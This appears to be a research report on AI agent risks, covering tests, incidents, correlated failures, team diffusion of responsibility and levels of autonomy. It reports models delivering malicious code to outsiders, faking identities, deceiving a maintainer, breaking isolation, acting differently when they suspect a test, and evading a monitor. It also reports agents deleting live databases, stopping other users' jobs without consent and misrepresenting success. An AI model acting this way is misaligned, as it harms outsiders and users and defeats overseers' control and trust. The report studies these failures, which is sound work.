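| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Anthropic: took at least one severely harmful action |
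|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Both tests put Mythos 5 far ahead of the other models, but their figures for Mythos 5.1 differ a hundredfold. This is partly because Anthropic counted steps such as faking an identity, while AISI's figures cover only the final step of an attack. They don't count the false identity that Opus 4.8 created in 27% of AISI's runs, for example. The ranking of models is therefore more reliable than any of the percentages.

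Among the other models AISI tested, GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs its reasoning correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. The newer Claude models' good results are also uncertain, because these models raised the possibility that their alignment was being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. AISI can't tell how much the newer models have improved and how much they have become better at recognising a test.

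When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't complete an attack, their written reasoning mainly cited a practical obstacle. The newer Claude models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra mainly reasoned that the attack was harmful or outside the task. If only practical obstacles stop a model, it may attack more often as it becomes more capable.

### Sorting the cases by cause

These incidents have at least four kinds of cause, and most involve more than one. The agent may get a fact wrong that it could have checked. It may have access to things its task doesn't require. It may pursue its goal by a method that whoever set the goal didn't anticipate. It may also disregard a limit that someone had given it or that its own reasoning had acknowledged.

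| Case | Plain error | Too much access | Unforeseen method | Known limit disregarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Unclear | Yes, to the live database | No; the deletion didn't serve the task | Yes, the freeze |
| PocketOS | Yes, about what the volume held | Yes, through a token that allowed deletion | Partly; it took the token from an unrelated file | Yes, by the founder's account |
| Gemini CLI | Yes, about the missing folder | No | No | No |
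| Early Opus 4.6 | Yes; it broke its own target | Yes | Partly; it turned to other machines | No clear limit |
| Opus 4.7 | Yes, about whose system it was | Yes | No; it made the expected kind of attack on the wrong company | Partly; it knew that the company was real |
| Mythos 5 and the software library | Partly; its reasoning called the library simulated | Yes | Yes, in the lengths it went to | Yes; it had reasoned that doing this on the real internet was wrong |
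| Internal research model | Yes; it took strangers' systems for part of the exercise | Yes | Yes | No; it stopped on recognising a real company |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's test | Partly; its reasoning called the people simulated | Yes, deliberately | Yes, including deceiving the maintainer | Partly; the maintainer was outside the task, but nobody had ruled out deception |
| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | No sign of one | No; they broke out of isolation | Yes | Yes, the isolation itself |
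| False murder tip | Unclear | Yes, to live websites | Unclear | Unclear |

AISI's case and the attack on Hugging Face best support the claim that agents reach their goals by harmful methods nobody foresaw. The software-library case also supports it, but less strongly. Anthropic thinks publishing a package may have been the puzzle's intended solution, so the surprise was mainly how much the agent did to publish one. The losses in ordinary use barely support the claim. Replit's agent and Gemini CLI destroyed data without getting closer to their goals, and only the PocketOS agent used an unexpected method, borrowing a token.

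The strong cases all come from hacking exercises with the safeguards off, where an agent's job is to find a way in that somebody overlooked. That is a good reason not to expect the kettle shop's refund agent to invent false identities soon. The problem remains, though, because the testers were specialists who expected ingenuity and still failed to anticipate that the agents would target outsiders.

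Access is the most common factor, present in eight of the ten cases. It is also the easiest to fix, since a company can separate its live database or issue a narrower token without understanding the model. In the attack on Hugging Face, however, the agents defeated the restriction, which makes that case a worrying exception.

The cases also differ in whether a person would have prevented the harm. Opus 4.7's runs went on for many hours, so a supervisor who saw it handling hundreds of real users' records would have had time to stop it. The PocketOS deletion took seconds, so a person could have prevented it only by reviewing the command before it ran. If the agent had described the command as removing an unused staging volume, a busy programmer might well have approved it.

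### The missing denominator

Calculating a rate from a list of incidents requires knowing how many runs had none. The available figures for tests differ nearly two-thousandfold. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (8%), while Anthropic's July review found attacks on real systems in 6 of 141,006 (about one in 23,500). Most of the difference probably reflects how much opportunity the agents had. All of AISI's agents had open internet access and a very hard task, whereas Anthropic counted every run in which a model might have been able to get online.

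Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. An initial pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

This is the best available evidence that such incidents are rare in Anthropic's own testing and training. Most of the 481 million runs gave the model no chance to harm an outsider, so four divided by 481 million is not a measure of the risk. The search also looked for signs of internet access, so it wasn't designed to detect an agent that wiped a local database.

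The reviewer may also have missed incidents. When Anthropic applied one of its existing monitors to the software-library run, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about 50%. It is reassuring that the scan found all four known cases again, but Anthropic knew about them when it set up the scan. The phrase "similar or worse severity" also does not rule out less severe harm. The false murder tip dates from July, but the public did not hear about it until October.

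Whether incidents are discovered depends heavily on who is looking. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had published its own case. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI went back through about 40,000 old transcripts after its incident. The cluster of disclosures in the summer of 2026 therefore reflects a burst of searching, and doesn't by itself show that agents had suddenly become more dangerous. A company that keeps good logs and publishes what it finds will also look worse than one that does neither.

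Reports from ordinary use are even more haphazard. Lemkin and Crane wrote publicly about their losses, but a shop whose agent refunds the wrong customers may never notice the mistake. If agents do ten million tasks a day, one serious loss per million tasks would mean 3,650 losses a year, and one per hundred million would mean about 37. A handful of well-known cases is compatible with either rate if most victims don't notice their losses or don't report them.

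Two measurements from real work come closer to a rate of harm, though neither counts damage. Zhang's study of coding sessions found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI reported that 0.76% of its internal traffic showed signs that a model thought it was in a simulation. Measuring the rate of actual loss would require checking a random sample of ordinary runs for what each one changed, including those nobody had complained about.

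## Many agents at once: shared errors and divided responsibility

A company can run a thousand copies of a refund agent almost as easily as one. If each copy has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, the company should expect an average of ten failures a day, the same as with a thousand equally reliable clerks. But the clerks mostly make separate mistakes, whereas the copies run on the same model with the same instructions and may all fail on the same day.

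### How failures add up

Suppose each of n agents fails on a given day with probability p. Let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' failures, where 0 means that one failure is no guide to another and 1 means that the agents always fail together. The expected number of failures is np whatever the correlation. The variance, which measures how widely the number swings around that average, is:

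n·p(1−p)·[1 + (n−1)ρ]

The part before the square brackets is the variance for n unrelated agents. The term (n−1)ρ accounts for how each agent's failures tend to coincide with those of the n−1 others. The standard deviation, or typical size of the swing, is the square root of the variance. For a thousand agents and a 1% failure rate, the standard deviation grows quickly with the correlation.

| Correlation ρ | Expected failures a day | Standard deviation | What happens |
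|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | About 3 | Nearly every day has between 1 and 20 failures |
| 0.1 | 10 | About 32 | Many days have few failures or none, and some have a great many |
| 1 | 10 | About 99 | 99 days in 100 have no failures, and the other has 1,000 |

If each failure costs £1,000, an insurer has to collect an average of £10,000 a day in all three cases. With unrelated failures, an insurer able to pay out £20,000 in a day would fall short about once every two years. With perfectly correlated failures, it would need £1 million, and more if it insured more copies. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) puts the correlation for agents on a shared base model near one, so it allows no discount for spreading risk across them.

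That is too high for many kinds of failure. A copy that misreads one smudged letter fails alone, because the others are reading different letters. The correlation approaches 1 when all the copies share the cause, such as a model update, a badly worded instruction or a broken tool.

Correlation also changes emergency staffing needs. Two employees who can each correct ten failures a day would easily handle unrelated failures. If failures were perfectly correlated, the two employees would usually have nothing to do, then face a backlog of a thousand that takes 50 days to clear. But a thousand simultaneous failures are hard to miss, so they may be detected sooner, and one repair can fix every copy of the agent.

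A company that knows ρ still can't tell how bad its worst day could be. Suppose the agents fail independently on nine days in ten, but on the tenth there is a 1% chance that they all fail and otherwise they all work. All thousand then fail together on about one day in 1,000. Now suppose instead that about one day in eleven brings around 109 failures and the rest bring none. Both patterns have an average of ten failures a day, a correlation of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 32, but a plan for handling 200 failures a day would be enough only for the second.

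### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Using models from several developers may lower the correlation but is unlikely to remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second comparison, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

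Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people fall for them too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares models with human forecasters. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the typical figure between human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. This suggests that a thousand clerks would make more varied errors than the models, though the clerks wouldn't be fully independent either, since they share a refund policy and perhaps a training course.

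The results depend on the task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, although most of the other models were closely correlated with one another. In the forecasting study, the correlation for the same pair was 0.74. A company therefore needs to measure how often the models it uses fail together on the company's own tasks.

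Measurements of shared error also need to cover more than pairs of models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers a set of mathematics problems and found that all 67 failed on 5.2% of them. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, and any mistake in the answer key would look like a shared failure. Still, as with the two patterns with a correlation of 0.1, the figure for pairs did not determine how often everything fails at once.

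Agreement between models can be useful when they are right. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which language models traded alongside programs that bought and sold at random. The price followed the asset's true value more closely as the share of language models increased. The researchers then gave every model the same commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. In a market made up entirely of language models, the pricing error rose to five to seven times the error random traders produced.

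The comparison with random traders exaggerates the problem, because random traders couldn't read the commentary and so couldn't be misled by it. The commentary also told the models to trade on the lower value, so some of the damage came from their following instructions. Human traders follow one another into bad trades too. But the simulation shows why adding agents doesn't average away a mistake they all share.

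*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that critics have been too quick to condemn using one algorithm for all decisions of a certain kind. Hedden and Raghavan doubt, for instance, that this makes people more likely to be shut out of every opportunity. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had chosen applicants at random. However, 20 employers with perfect judgement would also agree about who was unqualified, so shared mistakes explain only part of that 20%.

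### The Flash Crash of 2010

Programs can also fail together by reacting to one another, even if they have nothing in common. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by nearly 700 points and recovered within minutes. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated for almost five months, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* collects their findings. Gensler (2010), the CFTC's chairman, summarised them for the US Senate in *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler*.

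At about 2:30 pm, when traders were already nervous about European debt, a large investor used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The investor set the program to target 9% of all trading in the contract but set no minimum price or time for the sale, so the program would keep selling however far the price fell. Other firms' programs bought the falling futures and sold the corresponding shares to profit from the price difference, which spread the fall to the stock market.

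The program's target was based on trading volume, so it sold faster whenever others traded more. If everyone else traded 9,100 contracts in a minute, it would sell 900, and if they traded 45,500, it would sell 4,500, even if much of the extra trading came from programs reacting to its own sales. At the hearing recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Examining the Efficiency, Stability, and Integrity of the U.S. Capital Markets* (2011), Senator Jack Reed called the result a "vicious feedback loop". The futures price began to recover after an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the contract for five seconds.

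Better testing could have found the fault in Knight's router. In the regulators' account of the Flash Crash, the damage came from programs doing roughly what their owners had designed them to do, so testing each one alone would probably have revealed nothing.

The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) later complicated this account. It describes a trader who admitted using a program to place large sell orders that he intended to cancel. On the day of the crash, these made up 20–29% of sell orders waiting in the futures market. The orders contributed to the imbalance between sellers and buyers that preceded the collapse, although his program had been running for hours by then. Programs that base decisions on one another's actions can be misled by anyone who fakes those actions.

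### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides failures among agents into three types. In miscoordination, agents with compatible goals fail to work together. In conflict, their goals clash. In collusion, they cooperate at someone else's expense. One of the report's case studies is about pricing algorithms at German petrol stations.

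The report also lists seven conditions that make such failures more likely. Agents may know different things, be linked in ways that spread errors, face competition that rewards bad behaviour, or enter feedback loops like the one in 2010. They may be unable to make promises that others can trust. A group may behave in ways that none of its members would alone, and every connection between agents gives attackers another way to get in.

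Identical agents can fail to coordinate simply because they all make the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could finish all eight jobs only if at least six agents chose option A and at least two chose option B. In one test with 24 groups, each agent saw a number. When all the agents in a group saw the same number, agents chose A 160 times out of 216. When each saw a different number, they chose A 158 times, but the choices varied more within each group, and nine groups finished every job.

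### Diffusion of responsibility

People are less likely to deal with a problem when others could do it instead, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in language-model agents. It compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The manager split the job into eight parts, one for each programmer.

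One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had two incompatible goals, to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Catching 95% of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if the other 73 cost only $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

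The researchers ran most combinations of model and set-up about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's, equivalent to missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On another job, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of between 12 and 17. So how well a model does alone, or in a team on one job, doesn't reliably predict how well its team will do on a different job.

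The teams tested the finished sepsis program less often than single agents, found harmful results less often, and were less likely to try to fix those they found. Differences in these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. This evidence is limited because the model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support every label with a quotation. On the news job, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

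The tests of remedies are better evidence because the researchers changed the teams themselves. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models on the sepsis job. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's code. On the sepsis job, this brought teams back to about the level of a single agent.

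Staying within an assigned task isn't a fault in itself. Mythos 5 attacked an outside project in July, and AISI would have preferred that it stay within its task. The teams' agents mostly kept to the boundaries the manager had set, but none was assigned to check whether the finished program would let patients die.

### Separate agents for separate people

Agents that work for different people may have no common goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied 77 scenarios in which several users needed the same limited resource. In each scenario, it compared one coordinating agent that served everybody with a team in which each user had their own agent. The table shows results for teams that could exchange messages, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

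| Shared resource | Model | One coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for adding code before a deadline | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic's appointment calendar | Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, groups shared a food order or a booking, and the coordinator granted one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

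Agents in larger teams were often less likely to act. When 4 Sonnet 5 agents shared the computing budget, 66% of them took some action, but when 16 shared it, only 10% did. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the proportion dropped from 82% to 25%. GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher overall, though that would not help a researcher whose job was stopped.

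More communication didn't always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could send messages succeeded in 70% of cases, compared with 81% for those that could share only the calendar and patient notes. Better instructions had a larger effect. When the researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call, Opus 5 teams reached 95% and Sonnet 5 teams 92%. Both beat the coordinator, but the coordinator hadn't been given those instructions and might have improved with them.

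An extra agent that directed the others also helped with the computing budget. When it was told to put the most valuable jobs first, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator. Paliskara and colleagues point out that such a leader may not exist when different people's agents happen to meet. Somebody would have to appoint it, and users with competing interests would have to accept its decisions.

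### When agents can check one another

Using many agents should also let one catch another's mistakes. If the refund agent gets 1% of cases wrong and a second agent catches 90% of those errors, only 0.1% of cases end up wrong. If both agents have exactly the same blind spots, the second catches nothing and the error rate stays at 1%.

Real models are somewhere in between. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading other models' answers overrated those weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns of the same problem when models write, defend and test a company's software. It cites an experiment in which coding agents using 23 models wrote 48 versions of one program, and the versions often failed together.

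Combining models works best when they fail on different questions. Chen found that a varied group did better than repeated answers from one model of similar quality. But someone still has to know which answer to trust. On a mix of standard tests, the best single model got 92.3% right. Always picking a model with the correct answer, when there was one, would have raised that to 96.7%, but none of the four automatic selection methods Chen tried achieved even a tenth of that gain. A kettle shop could instead send a case to a clerk when two models disagree, though this wouldn't catch the errors they share.

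Checking has also worked better when the evidence was simple, as in Zhong and colleagues' short programming problems, or when the checker couldn't see the agent's reasoning, as in Anthropic's software-library incident.

Some effective checks don't require a different model. The safety lead in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams ran on the same model as the other programmers, but it was responsible for the whole system and had the authority to change it. In Paliskara and colleagues' group orders, agents often paid before reading messages from the others. The researchers reran failed orders with a simple software rule that blocked payment until the agent had read those messages. Agents running on Opus 5 honoured the user's request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the rule.

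## How much judgement people hand over, and how much they should

The most detailed public figures on how much autonomy people give agents come from Anthropic, which sells agents. Its paper *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) drew on two sets of records. One came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose sessions the company could follow from start to finish. The other was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by other organisations' agents running on Anthropic's models. Anthropic could see each of these calls and the text around it but couldn't reconstruct the whole run.

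### Approvals and interruptions

By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action, but the user can turn this off. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. People with about ten sessions stopped it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.) Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from checking each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

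Other explanations are possible. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Users who reach 750 sessions also liked the agent enough to keep using it, so automatic approval may rise partly because less satisfied users have stopped using it.

Interrupting an agent can't replace approving its actions when it can do damage quickly. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, and the agent at PocketOS deleted a live database in nine seconds. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, preventing damage wasn't among the five most common reasons, though some of the corrections may have prevented it. People supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Experienced users' higher rate of interruption suggests that they are paying attention, but not that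 they catch dangerous actions in time.

Claude Code also pauses to ask questions. On the most complex tasks it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of these pauses it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. Pausing returns some decisions to the user, provided the agent identifies the ones that matter, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

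In the sample of tool calls, 80% came from agents that seemed to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. A Claude model labelled the calls, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data. When staff checked the method by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it labelled a call as having no human involvement, but it sometimes labelled a call as involving a person when nobody was involved. The 73% is therefore an upper bound, and roughly 270,000 or more of the calls had no visible human involvement, although customers may have reviewed some of the results later.

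Only 0.8% of the calls seemed irreversible, but that is 8,000 in every million. The figure is a poor measure of harm because it can overstate or understate it. A routine email to a customer can't be unsent but usually does no damage. Closing a complaint unread can do harm even though the complaint can be reopened, because somebody has to notice the mistake first.

People were less involved in more complex tasks. Claude classified 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, as having some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests this may be because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

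All this describes one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering. People have since delegated more. In a later report on about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic put average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week. By September, OpenAI was saying that agents did three days' work for every day its human researchers did (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). Even if a researcher could check work three times as fast as a person could do it, checking three days' work would take a full day.

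### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng and colleagues, describes five roles for the user. It illustrates them with an agent that researches and writes a report, but they fit the kettle shop's complaints queue just as well.

| Level | User's role | At the kettle shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The clerk handles each case and asks the agent to find an order or suggest a sentence |
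| 2 | Collaborator | The clerk and the agent share out the cases, and the clerk can take over any of the agent's |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the clerk how generous to be with late claims |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or wants to pay more than £100 |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the clerk can read the log or switch it off |

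The shop could run the same model with the same tools at any of these levels. A consultant at level 3 gets an open question from the agent and has to think about it, while an approver at level 4 gets a finished proposal and can simply accept it, much as Skitka's students accepted their computer aid's instructions. The essay lists "meaningless rubber stamping" as an unsolved problem at level 4.

The essay treats an agent that must consult its user before each action as having little autonomy, so a programmer who approves every command isn't an approver in its sense. The experienced Claude Code user, who approves nothing in advance but interrupts to redirect the work, is closest to a consultant. Anthropic's data therefore shows users handing over more judgement, but they remain well short of level 5, where the user is an observer who can't redirect anything.

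Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, because small errors compound when nobody can correct them. They make exceptions for material so complex that a user's intervention would make the result worse, and for agents in closed environments where their mistakes can't reach anyone. The second exception looks weaker since the incidents of 2026, when agents in test environments reached real systems.

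They also propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent operates with a given model, tools and setting. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing any of them. To find the level, testers would first run the agent alone, then add more and more human help until it passed a set score. The result could reflect the agent's competence rather than its autonomy. An agent that never consults anyone and often fails would need a lot of help to pass, so it might receive a low level even though it acts unsupervised.

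*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the levels to 30 widely used agents, using public documents and correspondence with developers. Chat assistants mostly worked at levels 1 to 3. Browser agents, which click through websites on a person's behalf, worked at levels 4 and 5, and users of some had little chance to intervene before the agent finished. Business platforms often combined a low level during design with a high one in use. A manager sets up the agent step by step, and afterwards an incoming email or a change in a database starts it with nobody present. The kettle shop's manager could therefore design the agent carefully and never see it handle a case.

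Developers published little about whether these agents were safe. Only four of the 30 (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had a system card for the agent itself. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results. Four agents that ran autonomously had no documented way for a user to stop them. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, had the highest level of autonomy in the index, but Perplexity had published no safety evaluation of it.

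A developer may have run tests without publishing them, but a shop choosing between two agents can't take unpublished tests into account. Staufer and colleagues ran no tests of their own. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30.

### How METR measures a time horizon

How much autonomy people give an agent is a separate question from how much it can handle. METR measures the second with the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that METR expects the agent to complete half the time.

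METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the agent six times on each task. It then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, P, to the human time, t:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% horizon, the task length t at which P is one half, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the agent succeeds on 94% of 15-minute tasks, 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is only one hour.

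An agent's horizon is different from how long it can run by itself. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people, so an agent might need 40 minutes for a task that takes a person four hours, while a bad one could run all night on a task that takes a person 20 minutes. The even chance of success at the horizon is an average across tasks, not the chance on each one. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

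METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that software can score. The people METR times are more like new contractors than employees who know the project. The test includes no one like the kettle shop's clerk, who remembers last month's trouble with the same supplier.

METR warns that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it used until recently. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) lists 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those 31. Once a model passes most of the long tasks, there is very little evidence of the task length at which its success rate falls to half. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By June,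 METR (2026) could not set an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities using 38 of its hardest software tasks. It still judged the model unlikely to fully and reliably automate research projects that take several weeks.

Two reanalyses support the trend in time horizons more than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in human completion times changed the horizon's doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold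 increases.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and published the results in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, the task length grows from five hours to 40 in about 11 months. Most of the human completion times in the new task set are estimates.

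The models did less well at judging what was worth doing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below".

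Agents do less well on real work than the benchmark suggests. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff gave them, without human help. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasters have badly overestimated what agents can do. In Faisal's summary of that argument, the 80% horizon for real tasks is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer.

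OpenAI's two figures can both be right, because success may fall slowly as tasks get longer. An agent that completes nearly half of three-hour tasks may still fail one in five 15-minute tasks. The 80% figure is also very sensitive to bad tasks. If more than one request in five is impossible or too vague to carry out, no agent can reach 80% at any task length. Naam discusses impossible tasks as an objection, and they probably explain part of the gap. But vague requests are part of ordinary work, and a clerk who gets one asks the manager to clarify it.

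### The case for more autonomy

Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". It notes that METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, while only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasts longer than about 42 minutes. The comparison is weak, as Anthropic partly concedes, because METR's figure measures how long tasks take people, while the Claude Code figure measures how long the agent runs. If an agent did a five-hour task in 40 minutes, there would be no overhang.

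Anthropic's better evidence comes from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Intervening less often didn't prevent better results. But if the models and software improved over those months, the results might have been even better with the old level of supervision.

OpenAI makes a broader argument for delegation in *Research acceleration* (2026). It expects automated AI research to bring benefits including cheaper AI, better defences for critical infrastructure, and progress on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. It adds that these benefits don't by themselves justify rapid self-improvement by AI, and that people at the company still set priorities and decide whether to deploy a system. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist hopes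 for a slowdown.

Both companies earn more when customers delegate more, which is a reason to examine their evidence closely, but the benefits can still be real. Waymo's record suggests that insisting on a human driver would cause injuries, and a shop that makes customers wait a week for a person to approve a £40 refund also does them some harm.

A fair test of the overhang would randomly assign similar tasks to more or less supervision, then count repairs and losses as well as finished work. If the less supervised runs finished sooner but took more work to fix, much of the unused benefit would disappear. Ordinary usage data isn't enough to test this, because users choose how closely to watch and probably watch most closely when they expect trouble.

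Anthropic also opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, arguing that they would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Skitka's experiments support this. But an argument against approving every action doesn't justify letting an agent delete a company's backups without asking.

### Against full autonomy

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face take the opposite view in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They compare the benefits and risks of agents at several levels of autonomy and conclude that the risks to people grow as users give up control, so they favour agents that leave a person some control. They call a system "fully autonomous" only if it can write and run its own code beyond limits people set in advance.

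One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers showed some 2,000 Soviet missiles on the way. People compared the separate warning systems and found that the attack wasn't real. If Wiener's imaginary war machine had received the same false data and had the authority to fire, it might have started a war.

Anthropic's data complicate the idea that risk rises with autonomy. Claude scored groups of similar tool calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Checking whether a computer system was running properly scored 8.0 for autonomy and only 1.1 for risk. Moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. What the agent could affect mattered more than how freely it worked. But these groups do different jobs, and Mitchell and colleagues could reply that a fair comparison would look at the same job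 done with more or less human control. An unsupervised agent moving the sodium would presumably be more dangerous than a supervised one.

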